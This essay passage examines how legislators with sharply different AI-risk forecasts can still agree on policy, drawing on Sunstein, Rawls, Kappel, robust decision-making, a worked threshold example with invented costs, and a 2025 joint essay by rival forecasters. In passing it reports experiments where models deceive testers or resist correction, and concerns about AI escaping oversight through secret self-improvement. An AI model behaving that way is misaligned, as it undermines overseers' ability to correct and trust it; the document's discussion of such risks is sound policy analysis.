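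Courtesy gives a negotiator no reason to leave a demonstrable error alone, but a forecast is rarely a demonstrable error, because a single event can hardly ever prove a probability wrong. If 2100 comes without a catastrophe, someone who gave it a 20% chance can reply that the more likely outcome happened. Even the experts who gave AI a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 did not make a demonstrable error, since things with a 30% chance happen often. Only a forecast of 0% would be plainly refuted.

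The beliefs behind a forecast are easier to test than the forecast itself. A forecaster who gives extinction a higher probability than the death of at least a tenth of humanity over the same period has made an error of logic. A sceptic whose forecast is low because they believe AI can only repeat what people have already worked out has made an error of fact, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. Either side can point out such mistakes without disrespect, and some forecasts will change as a result. But a wide gap may remain after all these corrections, and then neither side is entitled to treat the other's number as a plain mistake.

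This does not fully restore the argument from respect, which protects people's defining commitments, because a forecast may not be one of them. The philosopher Harry Brighouse argued that a major change in our moral beliefs supports a change in our identities, but a change in our empirical beliefs does not. Bellolio (2025), in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, disputes this, citing research on "cultural cognition", the tendency to accept facts that fit one's worldview and reject those that don't. In the United States, a person's view of climate change now goes with their views on abortion and guns, and it shows others which group they belong to. Forecasts about AI could also become tied to group identity. A researcher who has left a well-paid job over the danger may already hear a challenge to the forecast as a challenge to that decision, though most legislators have probably staked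 much less on their own forecasts.

Sunstein's exception for genuine problems applies when the parties have looked for a rule that each could support given its own forecast and found none. They then have to argue about the forecasts or give up.

### Rawls on evidence and controversial science

Rawls called the sources of reasonable disagreement the "burdens of judgment", which include complex and conflicting evidence, vague concepts, and people's different experiences. All of these are present in the dispute over AI risk, so on his account both those who worry about it and those who are sceptical can be reasonable. Some factual disputes are not reasonable in this sense. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon argues that people cannot reasonably deny that the climate has warmed or that humans caused the warming. No finding about AI risk has comparable support.

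Yet Rawls strictly limited the facts that citizens may use to justify laws to one another. They may appeal to common sense and to "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial", but not to elaborate economic theories that are in dispute.

Read literally, this rule excludes every forecast in the dispute. A legislator could not defend the testing bill by saying that AI has a 20% chance of destroying civilisation, and an opponent could not reply that the chance is 0.12%. The median expert estimate of 5% would be excluded too, because experts disagree about the chance. Both legislators could still cite undisputed results from tests of particular AI models.

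How much else they could cite depends on whose disagreement makes a claim controversial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for instance, experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on the chance of a large AI-driven disaster by 2050, but the public gave a much lower figure. In *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* (2016), Karin Jønch-Clausen and Klemens Kappel argue that Rawls never explained when science counts as non-controversial and had no viable justification for excluding controversial science.

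The rule treats high and low forecasts alike, but in practice it helps opponents of new laws. If a bill's supporters cannot give their main reason, the bill fails, and its opponents need not say anything about risk. Kappel (2017) replies in *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy* that he doubts doing nothing is a neutral option in such cases. A government that relaxed its rules on genetically modified crops would be adopting a different set of coercive rules. By the same reasoning, a country without an AI law still enforces AI companies' property rights and contracts against people who think the companies may get them killed. The state would then owe those people a justification that does not rest on a low forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor would disagree, since they think restrictions on freedom carry a special burden of proof.

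Rawls meant his rule for constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, such as who may vote, which religions the state must tolerate and who may hold property. Ward and Creel point out in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* that science more often bears on smaller questions, such as emissions standards for vehicles or vaccination rules for children. Whether to pass an AI testing bill looks like one of these smaller questions. If so, Rawls's rule does not stop anyone from citing a forecast in the debate, but his overlapping consensus does not help anyone pass the bill either, because it is a consensus on basic principles rather than on a single statute.

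Someone who believes the 20% forecast might answer that nothing is more basic than whether a company may risk everyone's life. A sceptic would regard the same bill as ordinary product regulation. The two would then have to agree on the forecast before they could decide whether they may use forecasts.

Rawls's model is more useful on how people settle facts. He thought that citizens need shared "guidelines of inquiry" as well as shared principles of justice, because they cannot apply the principles without rules of evidence. For AI, such guidelines might determine who tests a model, which results count and who gets to see them. People worried about AI can support independent testing because they expect it to reveal danger, while sceptics can support it because they expect it to find little. Neither side needs a promise that the results will favour its view, although such rules are easier to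 follow before the results are in.

### Kappel's problem

Rawls and Sunstein both assume that the losers of a dispute can accept a decision they think is wrong. Philosophers call a decision legitimate when it has a feature that gives the losers a reason to go along with it. Kappel asks what that feature could be when the dispute is about facts. He noticed that political philosophers had written a great deal about legitimacy when people disagree about values but almost nothing about legitimacy when they disagree about facts.

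He imagines a country in which one large group, the Affirmers, firmly believes some factual claim and another, the Deniers, firmly rejects it. The two groups have the same values and would choose the same policy if they agreed on the claim. They have debated it for a long time, and each group has a theory of how the other can seem rational and still be badly mistaken. Their disagreement resembles Ann and Ben's, except that Ann and Ben hold probabilities rather than firm beliefs.

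Kappel sets five requirements for legitimacy:

- A person can think that a policy is legitimate and still think it wrong.
- In a political system that works properly, at least one of the options is legitimate.
- People on both sides can find out which option that is, and agree on it.
- The features that make a policy legitimate also make it more likely to be right, if there is a right answer.
- Believing that a policy is legitimate gives people some moral reason to comply with it.

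He then goes through eight things that might make a policy legitimate and finds that each can fail at least one requirement.

| What might make the policy legitimate | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Both groups would choose it if they knew the truth | They disagree about the truth, so they cannot agree on which policy this is |
| Both would choose it if they were fully rational | Each group thinks that its own belief is the rational one. If both beliefs are rational, no single policy follows |
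| Both would choose it if their beliefs were reasonable | Both groups may already be reasonable, and they want different policies |
| It ranks highest among the options that both can accept | If there are only two options and the groups rank them in opposite orders, neither option is higher |
| It follows from the factual beliefs that both groups share | It ignores the disputed fact, so it may be far from the right policy |
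| It follows from a majority vote on the disputed fact | The majority may be wrong, and the losing group will believe that it is |
| It follows from what the experts believe | The groups disagree about who the experts are |
| Elected politicians chose it on whatever view of the facts they thought fit | Their view of the facts may be irresponsible, and the losers will think so |

People usually try to settle a factual dispute by asking experts, but the AI case shows that this can fail when each side can make a decent case for its own kind of expert. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the concerned group, which put the risk at 20%, better fits the definition of an expert as someone who works on the subject. The sceptics, who put it at 0.12%, better fit the definition of an expert as someone with a record of accurate forecasts. Neither figure represents the view of a whole profession.

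Kappel notes that Rawls's rule on uncontroversial science requires roughly this reliance on shared beliefs alone. Kappel objects that people may end up with a policy that everyone involved would consider far from the best, and sometimes with a catastrophic one. If AI does have a high chance of causing a catastrophe, a government that sets that question aside will choose its policy as if the danger did not exist.

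Kappel's account needs adjusting to fit forecasts. He counts a policy as correct if both groups would rank it highest once they knew the truth about the disputed claim. This works for a question such as whether a crop is poisonous. But if everyone knew that AI would cause a catastrophe, they would want something much stronger than a testing bill, and if they knew that it would not, they would not need the bill for that purpose. The bill makes sense for people who do not know whether AI will cause a catastrophe. For AI, then, a good procedure is one that tends towards the probability that the evidence best supports. Nobody can check that probability directly, even afterwards, so the losers can always say that the procedure got it wrong.

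Kappel rejects the idea that legitimacy matters only in disputes about values. Liberals think it matters partly because moral and religious questions are so hard to settle, and some factual questions are just as hard. He is more interested in the possibility that different things make a policy legitimate in different cases. He also suggests that where no option is legitimate, people may have to choose on other grounds, such as expected benefit or fairness.

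Letting the source of legitimacy vary seems the most promising of these for AI. Both sides might trust the same laboratory to find out whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, and they could let elected politicians decide how much weight to give an extinction forecast. The problem with looking for a mutually acceptable option is also less serious than it looks in the table. In Kappel's example, he would rather spend his holiday in Denmark and his wife would rather go to Poland, but Italy is the second choice of both. The method fails if Denmark and Poland are the only options, but legislators can usually draft another bill.

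### Expert consensus and shared standards

Kappel later argued, in *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection* (2021), that a factual claim belongs to public reason if and only if the scientific experts in the relevant, well-functioning institutions agree on it. He concedes that some rational and well-informed citizens will not accept this rule, but thinks liberals should insist on it anyway because it has good philosophical support. He calls this position dogmatism.

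The rule gives a clear answer on climate change, where citizens dispute what experts agree on. Where experts are split, it admits no one's forecast, which leaves AI in the same position as under Rawls's own wording. To apply the rule, someone must also decide which institutions are relevant and whether they function well. AI companies employ many of the people who know most about their systems, and the two sides may disagree about whether these people are the best-informed experts or interested parties.

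Ward and Creel argue against requiring consensus. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, experts disagreed about whether masks and school closures worked, but governments had to act quickly and were arguably right to do so. The tobacco industry paid researchers to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, and a strict consensus rule would have rewarded this. Industry can also produce a premature consensus, for instance that a profitable new drug works. Under a strict consensus rule, companies with a great deal of money at stake in AI could delay any law by keeping a few experts in disagreement.

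Philosophers who reject consensus as the test often look to shared standards instead. In *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, Badano and Bonotti (2020) argue that a reason can justify a law if the people subject to the law share the standards for judging the reason, even if they don't accept the reason itself. The reason passes if the person offering it has made no gross mistake in applying those standards. For science, Badano and Bonotti take the standards from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that a good theory is accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and likely to lead to new findings. Scientists who accept all five may still weigh them differently, so disagreement among experts is normal. Badano and Bonotti conclude that Rawls was wrong to admit only uncontroversial conclusions.

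Ordinary citizens cannot judge whether a climate model meets these standards. Badano and Bonotti reply that it is enough that a person of normal ability could have learned to follow the science by choosing a different course in life. Bellolio (2019), in *Quine, Science, and Political Liberalism*, notes that for scientific reasons to count as public, liberals must assume that scientific reasoning is an improved form of everyday reasoning and not a different kind.

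On this view, both AI forecasts seem to qualify. People concerned about AI risk and sceptics both think that a forecast should fit the evidence and be internally consistent, but they weigh the evidence differently. A legislator could then cite either forecast, and the choice between them would go to a vote.

But Badano and Bonotti also require people to agree that the standards apply to the subject, which makes this less certain. They use this condition to exclude arguments for the existence of God. Kant accepted the analysis of concepts as a method but denied that it could tell us anything about God, so a believer who uses it to prove God's existence is not relying on a standard that Kantians share. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against extinction forecasts has the same form, since they accept forecasting for car accidents and asteroids but not for extinction by AI. If they are right, neither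 the figure of 20% nor the figure of 0.12% is a public reason.

Badano and Bonotti would probably resist the comparison, since AI belongs to the natural and social world that science studies. In medicine, some people rely on randomised trials while others also want evidence of biological mechanisms, and Badano and Bonotti treat this as a dispute within shared standards. The dispute over AI is not obviously deeper. The best argument that it is deeper is that science is committed to testable claims, and nobody can test a claim about extinction in time to use the result.

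Ward and Creel accept the general approach but think Kuhn's five standards are too broad to judge actual claims. They look to more specific standards, such as those for when a result in animals supports a conclusion about people. Suppose a drug slows a form of Parkinson's disease in rats. Researchers may disagree about whether it does the same in humans because they disagree about how far to trust animal studies, but they can all accept the weaker claim that it slows the disease in rats by four to six weeks. Ward and Creel call this kind of weakening "hedging" and recommend it because it replaces a claim that rests on disputed standards with one that rests on shared standards.

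A large part of the AI dispute has the same form. Safety researchers find that present models deceive their testers or resist correction in some experiments. People concerned about AI risk take these results as small-scale evidence about the behaviour of much more capable systems, while many sceptics think that inference is unwarranted. Both sides can accept a report that a particular model behaved in a certain way in a certain share of trials. They can also accept a conditional forecast, such as the median expert's 10% chance of catastrophe under rapid AI progress, if it is clearly attributed.

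Ward and Creel recognise that hedging can make a claim too vague to guide policy. They invent a forecast that the average temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century, which is nearly certain to be true but useless to policymakers. The real range of expert estimates for AI risk, 0% to 70% in the 2023 survey of researchers, is not much better. Every side can accept a legislator's statement that expert estimates fall within that range, but it would not help Ann or Ben decide how to vote.

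Bellolio takes up the more basic question of whether the state must justify its factual claims at all, and argues that it must. Many liberals have assumed otherwise, because experts can settle factual disputes and anyone who rejects their findings is unreasonable. Bellolio answers that citizens disagree about what counts as reliable knowledge, and that people who reject a scientific consensus often reason as well as those who accept it. They may simply have been unlucky in whom they chose to trust. Because the state will coerce them too, it owes them a justification, though it need not build their beliefs into the law.

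He also argues that most rules depend on both a factual claim and a moral one. For centuries the Church based its claim to rule western Europe partly on a decree in which the emperor Constantine had supposedly granted that power to the popes. The moral claim was that people should respect ancient decrees. Scholars then showed that someone at the papal court had forged the decree in about the eighth century, and the argument failed even though nobody had refuted the moral claim.

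If the state owes a justification even to people who reject what nearly all experts believe, it surely owes one to people whom many experts support. Whether a government passes the testing bill or drops it, it therefore owes those who disagree an explanation of how it judged the risk. Bellolio leaves open what would count as an adequate explanation, so a negotiator cannot use his argument to decide which facts to cite. Badano's *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries* extends the duty of public reason to scientists who advise policymakers. For AI, that would mean that an adviser who gives a minister a probability of catastrophe should also give grounds that people who doubt the figure can assess.

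### Stix and Maas's extension to AI policy

Stix and Maas, who proposed an incompletely theorized agreement on AI policy in 2021, thought the model already covers factual disputes. They wanted to bring together people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry about much more capable AI in the future. In their view, such agreements suit cases where both sides recognise an urgent practical problem but their disagreement looks intractable, either because nobody is likely to settle it soon or because people lack the time to reason it through. They say this can be true of pervasive scientific uncertainty as much as of ethical questions, especially when it is unclear where anyone could get the information to settle the matter.

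They suggest four areas in which the two groups could back the same policies:

- **Research norms.** One group fears that criminals or propagandists will misuse published AI research, and the other fears the open release of very advanced systems. Both could ask researchers to consider misuse before they publish.
- **Military AI.** Activists and lawyers from both groups had already worked together for years on international rules.
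- **Public debate.** Both groups want people to be able to make informed decisions, so both could support measures against AI-made disinformation.
- **Personal autonomy.** One group objects to companies and governments that use AI to steer people's behaviour now. The other fears that one party could someday use such tools to fix its own values in place indefinitely.

These are plausible, but they resemble Sunstein's endangered species more than the dispute between the concerned and the sceptics. Someone can worry about disinformation today without denying that advanced AI could be dangerous later, and in most of these areas the present harm is reason enough for the policy. A sceptic about catastrophe may also think that people exaggerate the present harms, and then none of the four areas gives them a reason to sign.

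Stix and Maas mostly assume that the model extends to factual disputes. They state the claim in a few sentences and do not check which of Sunstein's justifications still hold. Their main examples of success, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, are agreements among people with different values. They also cite three earlier disputes over technology, but as evidence that experts who cooperate have more influence on policy.

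Still, their two conditions offer the beginnings of an argument for covering factual disputes. If people must act and cannot settle a question in time, it hardly matters whether the question is moral or factual. The need to decide and the shortage of time are also the parts of Sunstein's case that carry over best. But the argument depends on whether the conditions are met. A dispute about extinction by 2100 does look intractable, but many disputes about timelines do not, as the Millennium Prize question shows.

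Urgency is a harder condition to apply, because it depends partly on the parties' forecasts. Someone who expects AI to automate all white-collar work before 2028 thinks rules are urgent. Someone who expects AGI after 2065 may see no hurry, at least about catastrophe, and prefer to wait for better evidence. Stix and Maas acknowledge that others could contest their judgements of urgency and intractability, but they expected many AI policy scholars to share them. That was reasonable for their purpose, since both of their groups already wanted AI policy. A negotiator dealing with committed sceptics cannot assume they will share those judgements.

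They acknowledge that the agreement could prove brittle if AI or its effects change a great deal, because the parties never worked out when they would stop agreeing. They also acknowledge that it is a stopgap, and that settling early on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer another. This second limit is more serious for facts than for values, because a factual dispute is more likely to be resolved. The groups may lose little by postponing a moral question, but if they stop testing each other's forecasts, they may miss an answer that was a year away.

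The remaining danger is that an agreement may be too vague. It may rest on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which everyone accepts and nobody can enforce, and the parties would then have given up their argument for nothing. Stix and Maas propose tying each agreement to a concrete policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. A person whose forecast is 20% and one whose forecast is 0.12% can each judge whether such a scheme is worthwhile.

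## Finding policies that both forecasts support

People who haven't resolved their disagreement over forecasts can still find policies they all support. They can do this by comparing their forecasts with each policy's decision threshold, which is the policy's cost divided by the part of the loss it could prevent.

### The lowest-forecast test

A negotiator can proceed in three steps:

1. Write down each party's forecast of the same event, over the same period and without the policy.
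2. For each policy, ask every party what it would cost, how large the loss would be and what share of the risk it would remove. Work out each party's threshold from those answers.
3. Keep the policies for which every threshold lies below the lowest forecast.

The sceptics put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and the concerned group puts it at 20%. In this example, both expect a catastrophe to do $10 trillion of damage. A duty to report AI accidents would cost $200 million, or 0.002% of that loss, and remove 5% of the risk. It is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.002% divided by 5%, or 0.04%, so both sides back it. A pause in training the most capable models would cost $200 billion, or 2% of the loss, and remove 40% of the risk. Its threshold is 5%, so only the concerned group backs it. The testing bill also fails to win support from both sides. The damage, costs and risk reductions here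 are invented, like the figures for that bill.

| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | Expected benefit at 0.12% | Expected benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | $200 million | 5% | 0.04% | $600 million | $100 billion |
| Testing bill | $20 billion | 10% | 2% | $1.2 billion | $200 billion |
| Pause | $200 billion | 40% | 5% | $4.8 billion | $800 billion |

A sceptic would still back the reporting duty if it removed only 2% of the risk, or if it cost nearly three times as much. The cost of the pause would have to fall a long way, to below $4.8 billion, before a sceptic supported it.

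This test is stricter than a deal requires. For both sides to sign today, each party's forecast only has to exceed that party's own threshold. Suppose a concerned negotiator thinks the reporting duty would remove 0.5% of the risk. Her threshold is then 0.4%, which fails the strict test, but she would still sign because her forecast is 20%. The advantage of the strict test is that she would continue to support any policy that passed it even if she adopted the sceptics' forecast.

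A negotiator should test each part of a bill separately. If someone added $300 million of paperwork with no safety benefit to the reporting duty, the package would have a threshold of 0.1% and would still pass the test. Useful measures can also overlap. If audits would catch most of the accidents that companies would otherwise report, the reporting duty removes less risk once the audits exist, and its threshold rises.

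When a policy brings economic gains but adds to the risk, the negotiator has to look at the highest forecast. Suppose a law that encouraged companies to publish their models for anyone to run were worth $10 billion and raised the risk of catastrophe by a hundredth of its present level. If the present risk is 0.12%, the added expected loss is $120 million, which a sceptic would accept. If it is 20%, the added loss is $20 billion, twice what the law is worth. The law breaks even at 10%, so both sides would support it only if every forecast were below that.

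A sceptic may also back a safety rule for reasons unrelated to extinction. The superforecasters' median forecast of a large AI-driven disaster by 2050, for instance, was 70%. If the disaster did $100 billion of damage, a reporting duty that cut its probability by a hundredth, from 70% to 69.3%, would save an expected $700 million, more than the duty costs. Someone who accepted these figures would back the duty even if they thought extinction impossible.

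### Agreeing on decisions before assumptions

People who plan dams, sea walls and water supplies have a similar problem, because their projects must last for decades in a climate that nobody can predict in detail. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank working paper by Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), recommended that these planners change the order in which they seek agreement.

The usual approach is to agree on assumptions about the future, then choose the policy that does best under them. This works poorly under "deep uncertainty", when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the future will develop, how likely each outcome is or how much it matters. Each party knows the assumptions will decide the result, so it pushes for the ones that favour the policy it already wants.

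Kalra and colleagues illustrate this with a plan to protect New Orleans against the strongest hurricanes, which would cost about $20 billion. They first calculated benefits of $1.3 billion or $6 billion, depending on how heavily they discounted the future. When they then varied the frequency of the storms, the damage and the side effects within reasonable limits, the benefits ranged from $0.6 billion to $92 billion. Such a calculation could not settle an argument between people who disagreed about the assumptions.

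They propose that planners first test every option under many assumptions, without asking anyone which are likely, and only then look for agreement on an option. In their main example, a local government has to choose one of three plans for a forest that affects flooding downstream. Its four experts expect different amounts of rain and different demand for timber. One plan is the best if the future resembles the past, but if rain and timber demand both increase, it scores −2 while the best plan scores 3. Kalra and colleagues call this gap of 5 the plan's regret. Neither of the other two plans ever scores more than 1 point below the best, so the officials can choose between them without deciding which expert is right.

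The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in southern California, used the method on a real plan. Climate models projected anything from a 19% fall to an 8% rise in winter rain and snow. Analysts calculated the plan's cost in 200 possible futures and found it unacceptably high in 120 of them. The agency then added more water recycling and more storage of surplus water, which cut that number to 25. Ratepayers who doubted climate change supported the new plan too. The World Bank's *Embracing uncertainty for better decision-making* says that with this approach people "can agree on a plan for very different reasons", which is close to Sunstein's definition of an incompletely theorized agreement.

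In the AI example, however, minimising the largest possible regret favours the pause, which the sceptics reject, over the policy that both sides support. Suppose the choice is between doing nothing, the reporting duty and the pause. If 0.12% is the right forecast, the reporting duty is best and the pause is about $196 billion worse. If 20% is right, the pause is best and the reporting duty is about $500 billion worse. Choosing the pause therefore limits the largest possible regret to about $196 billion. A sceptic would accept this reasoning only if they thought 20% might well be right, which would mean giving up most of their scepticism.

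Kalra and colleagues' method is also harder to use on AI. The water agency had computer models that could estimate the cost of a plan in each future, but nobody has a comparable model of how much an audit or a pause would reduce the risk from AI. The parties must also choose which futures to test. Kalra and colleagues say these should be "plausible", and a sceptic could reply that human extinction by AI is not. The parties would then disagree about which futures to test for the same reasons they disagreed about the forecasts.

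Their advice on designing policies carries over more easily. They favour policies that do well whatever happens, such as repairing leaks in water pipes, and policies that a government can reverse. They give the example of a city deciding whether to allow building on land that may flood. If the city forbids building, it can allow it later if the land proves safe, but it cannot easily remove a neighbourhood once it is built. Similarly, a legislature can repeal a reporting duty within a year if it proves pointless, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous AI model after thousands of people have copied it.

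### Doing without a single probability

Some people would refuse the first step of the lowest-forecast test because they think a single probability misrepresents what anyone knows about AI. Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, offers them an alternative. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) separates what the evidence supports from what it fails to rule out.

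Lohn imagines a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to the degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. At most four sides can have one, so the Plausibility of rolling a star is 4/6. A person who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The three numbers differ because we don't know what is on the other sides, and Lohn thinks most of our uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance of this sort.

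He therefore describes an expert's view with three numbers that add up to 100%: how certain the expert is that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it will not, and how much they do not know. The expert's probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. Lohn cites a study in which the concerned group gave a 25% chance of existential catastrophe and the sceptics 0.1%, and he shows that the evidence *for* catastrophe could look equally weak to both:

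| Group | Certain it will happen (Belief) | Certain it will not | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| The concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

On these numbers, the two groups disagree only about how good the evidence against catastrophe is and how much they don't know. The numbers are hypothetical, since nobody has put these questions to the two groups. Lohn suspects that the groups' Beliefs differ. The concerned were impressed by cases in which more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually come slowly.

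We can compare the table only roughly with the two policies' thresholds, because Belief is not a probability. The reporting duty's threshold of 0.04% is just below the Belief that both groups share. The pause's threshold of 5% is far above that Belief but far below both groups' Plausibility. So in either group, a person who acts only on positive evidence would support the reporting duty alone, and a person who acts on any danger they cannot rule out would support the pause as well. These two people would disagree about how much proof to demand, which is partly a question of values.

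Lohn's arithmetic is a weak basis for a deal, because the result depends heavily on how an analyst combines the experts' estimates. He takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they say they know nothing about the rest, their combined Belief is 32%. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, it is about 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling their conflict. Lohn concedes that such varied results are an important shortcoming. His advice to policymakers is more useful to a negotiator. He recommends that they keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

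### The joint essay of November 2025

The best-known agreement between people with opposed AI forecasts began at a two-day workshop that CSET held in July 2025. The participants included Sayash Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for questions about the near future on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini drafted a statement of what the two camps agreed on, and Kapoor, Larsen, Arvind Narayanan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland revised it with him until it represented their views. Asterisk published it on 12 November 2025.

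The two camps disagreed widely about the long run. Earlier that year, AI Futures Project had published a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that disputed six of their claims. Among these were that advanced AI will spread slowly, that the speed of AI progress is strictly limited, and that people can keep AI under control without solving alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as its makers intend.

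The first five of the essay's eleven points are forecasts. The authors disagree about what lies behind almost every one of them, as Asterisk makes clear:

| Shared forecast | Where the two camps still differ |
|---|---|
| Until strong AGI arrives, AI will be a normal technology that spreads gradually. | The *AI 2027* authors think it may stop being normal somewhat earlier. |
| If strong AGI arrives and enters use within the decade, the effects will not be normal. | Narayanan and Kapoor think developers cannot build it in a laboratory, because it has to learn from the real world. |
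| AI may outscore human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks, or standard tests, by 2027 or 2028. | Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The others take some benchmarks as evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. | The *AI 2027* authors expect developers to fix such failures within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. |
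| AI will matter at least as much as the internet. | The *AI 2027* authors think it will soon matter more than any other technology. |

The fourth forecast came with a prediction that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI's mathematical results in 2026 have already put that prediction in doubt.

A few months earlier, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen might not have agreed to the fourth point, that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. When they published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, so he could hardly have accepted it. Lifland's and Larsen's medians were both 2031. By November the medians had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen, and even then the three agreed "only barely", in the essay's words. Part of the agreement therefore came from one side changing its forecast.

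The other six points are mainly about policy, and do not depend on those dates in the same way.

Both sides agree that nobody has solved alignment. They want more research on it, and they want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none enough power to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor value alignment as one safeguard among several. *AI 2027* predicts that the other safeguards will work on weaker systems but fail as AI becomes superhuman, so on its forecast a great deal depends on solving alignment.

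They also agree that today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. *AI 2027* adds that it might one day be sensible to hand over important decisions, once the systems have been rigorously proven safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will continue to control AI and decide how to use it.

On transparency, the joint paper calls for laws requiring leading developers to disclose their safety measures. It also calls for independent audits of models during and after training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers and outside safety researchers. Governments would hire enough technical experts to follow the industry and evaluate its models. The paper gives joint reasons for these proposals rather than separate ones for each camp. Auditors' reports and expert officials would help a government notice a dangerous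 model if *AI 2027* is right, and deal with fraud, accidents and cyberattacks if it is wrong.

The tenth point is that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. The *AI 2027* team's agreement may be surprising, but the gains do not depend on a long timeline. People benefit immediately, they learn what AI does well and badly, and defenders can use it against attackers. The signers add that they are not recommending that people push AI into everything as fast as possible.

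Finally, the two camps disagree about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *AI 2027* predicts that this will lead to an explosion of ability, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles such as a lack of real-world data to slow it down. But both camps think rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous because nobody outside the company could oversee it, and both want governments to watch for it.

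Narayanan and Kapoor reached these policies without thresholds, since they reject cost-benefit analysis that relies on probabilities of catastrophe. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, advises policymakers to prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove false. These "no regret" policies include transparency rules, early warning systems, whistleblower protection and a duty to report harmful events. The reporting duty in the worked example therefore meets their standard as well as the lowest-forecast test, although they would not accept that test's arithmetic.

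### Whether a middle ground exists

Two months before the joint essay appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it is surprisingly hard to find a middle position between their outlook and *AI 2027*. They think each is a coherent account of how technology affects society, and that a person who takes pieces from both may contradict themselves. They add that if their own outlook is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole.

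Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar claim about policy in the earlier essay, where they write that compromise is "unlikely to work". If a government allowed only a few licensed companies to build powerful AI, this might help to contain a superintelligence, but they think it would make ordinary risks worse by concentrating power and leaving many services with the same weaknesses. Publishing models openly would have the opposite effects. A government that adopted half of each policy might not protect the public properly against either danger.

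This is a good reason not to settle a dispute by averaging forecasts. A negotiator who used the average forecast of about 10% would recommend a pause that the sceptics think is worth a fortieth of its cost. The lowest-forecast test does not need a middle forecast, because each party uses its own. If one side thinks licensing raises the risk, the negotiator drops licensing from the list. Narayanan and Kapoor answer their own objection in much the same way, saying shared policies matter more than shared beliefs. They were already working on the joint essay when they wrote this.

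Intermediate beliefs may also be easier to hold than they suggest. They acknowledge in the same post that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, so a reader can consistently accept one set and doubt the other. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out that each of the main claims about superintelligence combines a view of where AI is heading with a view of how fast and how far it will go, so a person can accept the direction and doubt the speed.

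Kapoor and colleagues draw a chart with one axis for how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and another for how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. They place themselves high on both. The chart helps show why someone can expect very capable AI without expecting sudden upheaval. But it does little to narrow the dispute with *AI 2027*, which argues that sufficiently capable AI would overcome the obstacles.

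### Whether the shared policies are too weak

A more serious objection is that policies acceptable to a sceptic may be nearly useless if the concerned are right. In the worked example, the reporting duty removes 5% of a 20% risk, which leaves 19%, while the pause would have left 12%. If the parties also agree on the costs and effects of each policy, any safety policy that passes the lowest-forecast test is one that the sceptics would have chosen without any influence from the concerned.

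Shakeel Hashim made this objection in January 2026 to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had just published an essay warning of AI beyond human control, bioterrorism and authoritarian takeover, and thought AI powerful enough to bring these dangers might be one or two years away. To reduce the danger of losing control, he proposed starting with transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which would produce information to help legislators write binding rules later. He worried that detailed rules written too early would be "safety theater", and laws are hard to undo.

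In Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, Hashim replied that this plan did not fit Amodei's own timeline. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and California did not pass SB 53 until September 2025. Since a light transparency law took almost three years, he saw no reason to expect binding rules within one. He also complained that Amodei never made clear whether transparency was the wisest first step or only the one politicians would accept. The same ambiguity can mislead people who use the lowest-forecast test, which identifies policies that everyone will accept now. A policy can pass the test and still be far too weak according to the forecast of someone who agrees to it.

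By June 2026 Amodei no longer thought transparency laws were enough, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. He called for rigorous testing and auditing of the most advanced models, as for cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and for government power to block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. He had earlier thought the risks too unclear for precise regulation, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that disrupted cybersecurity around the world.

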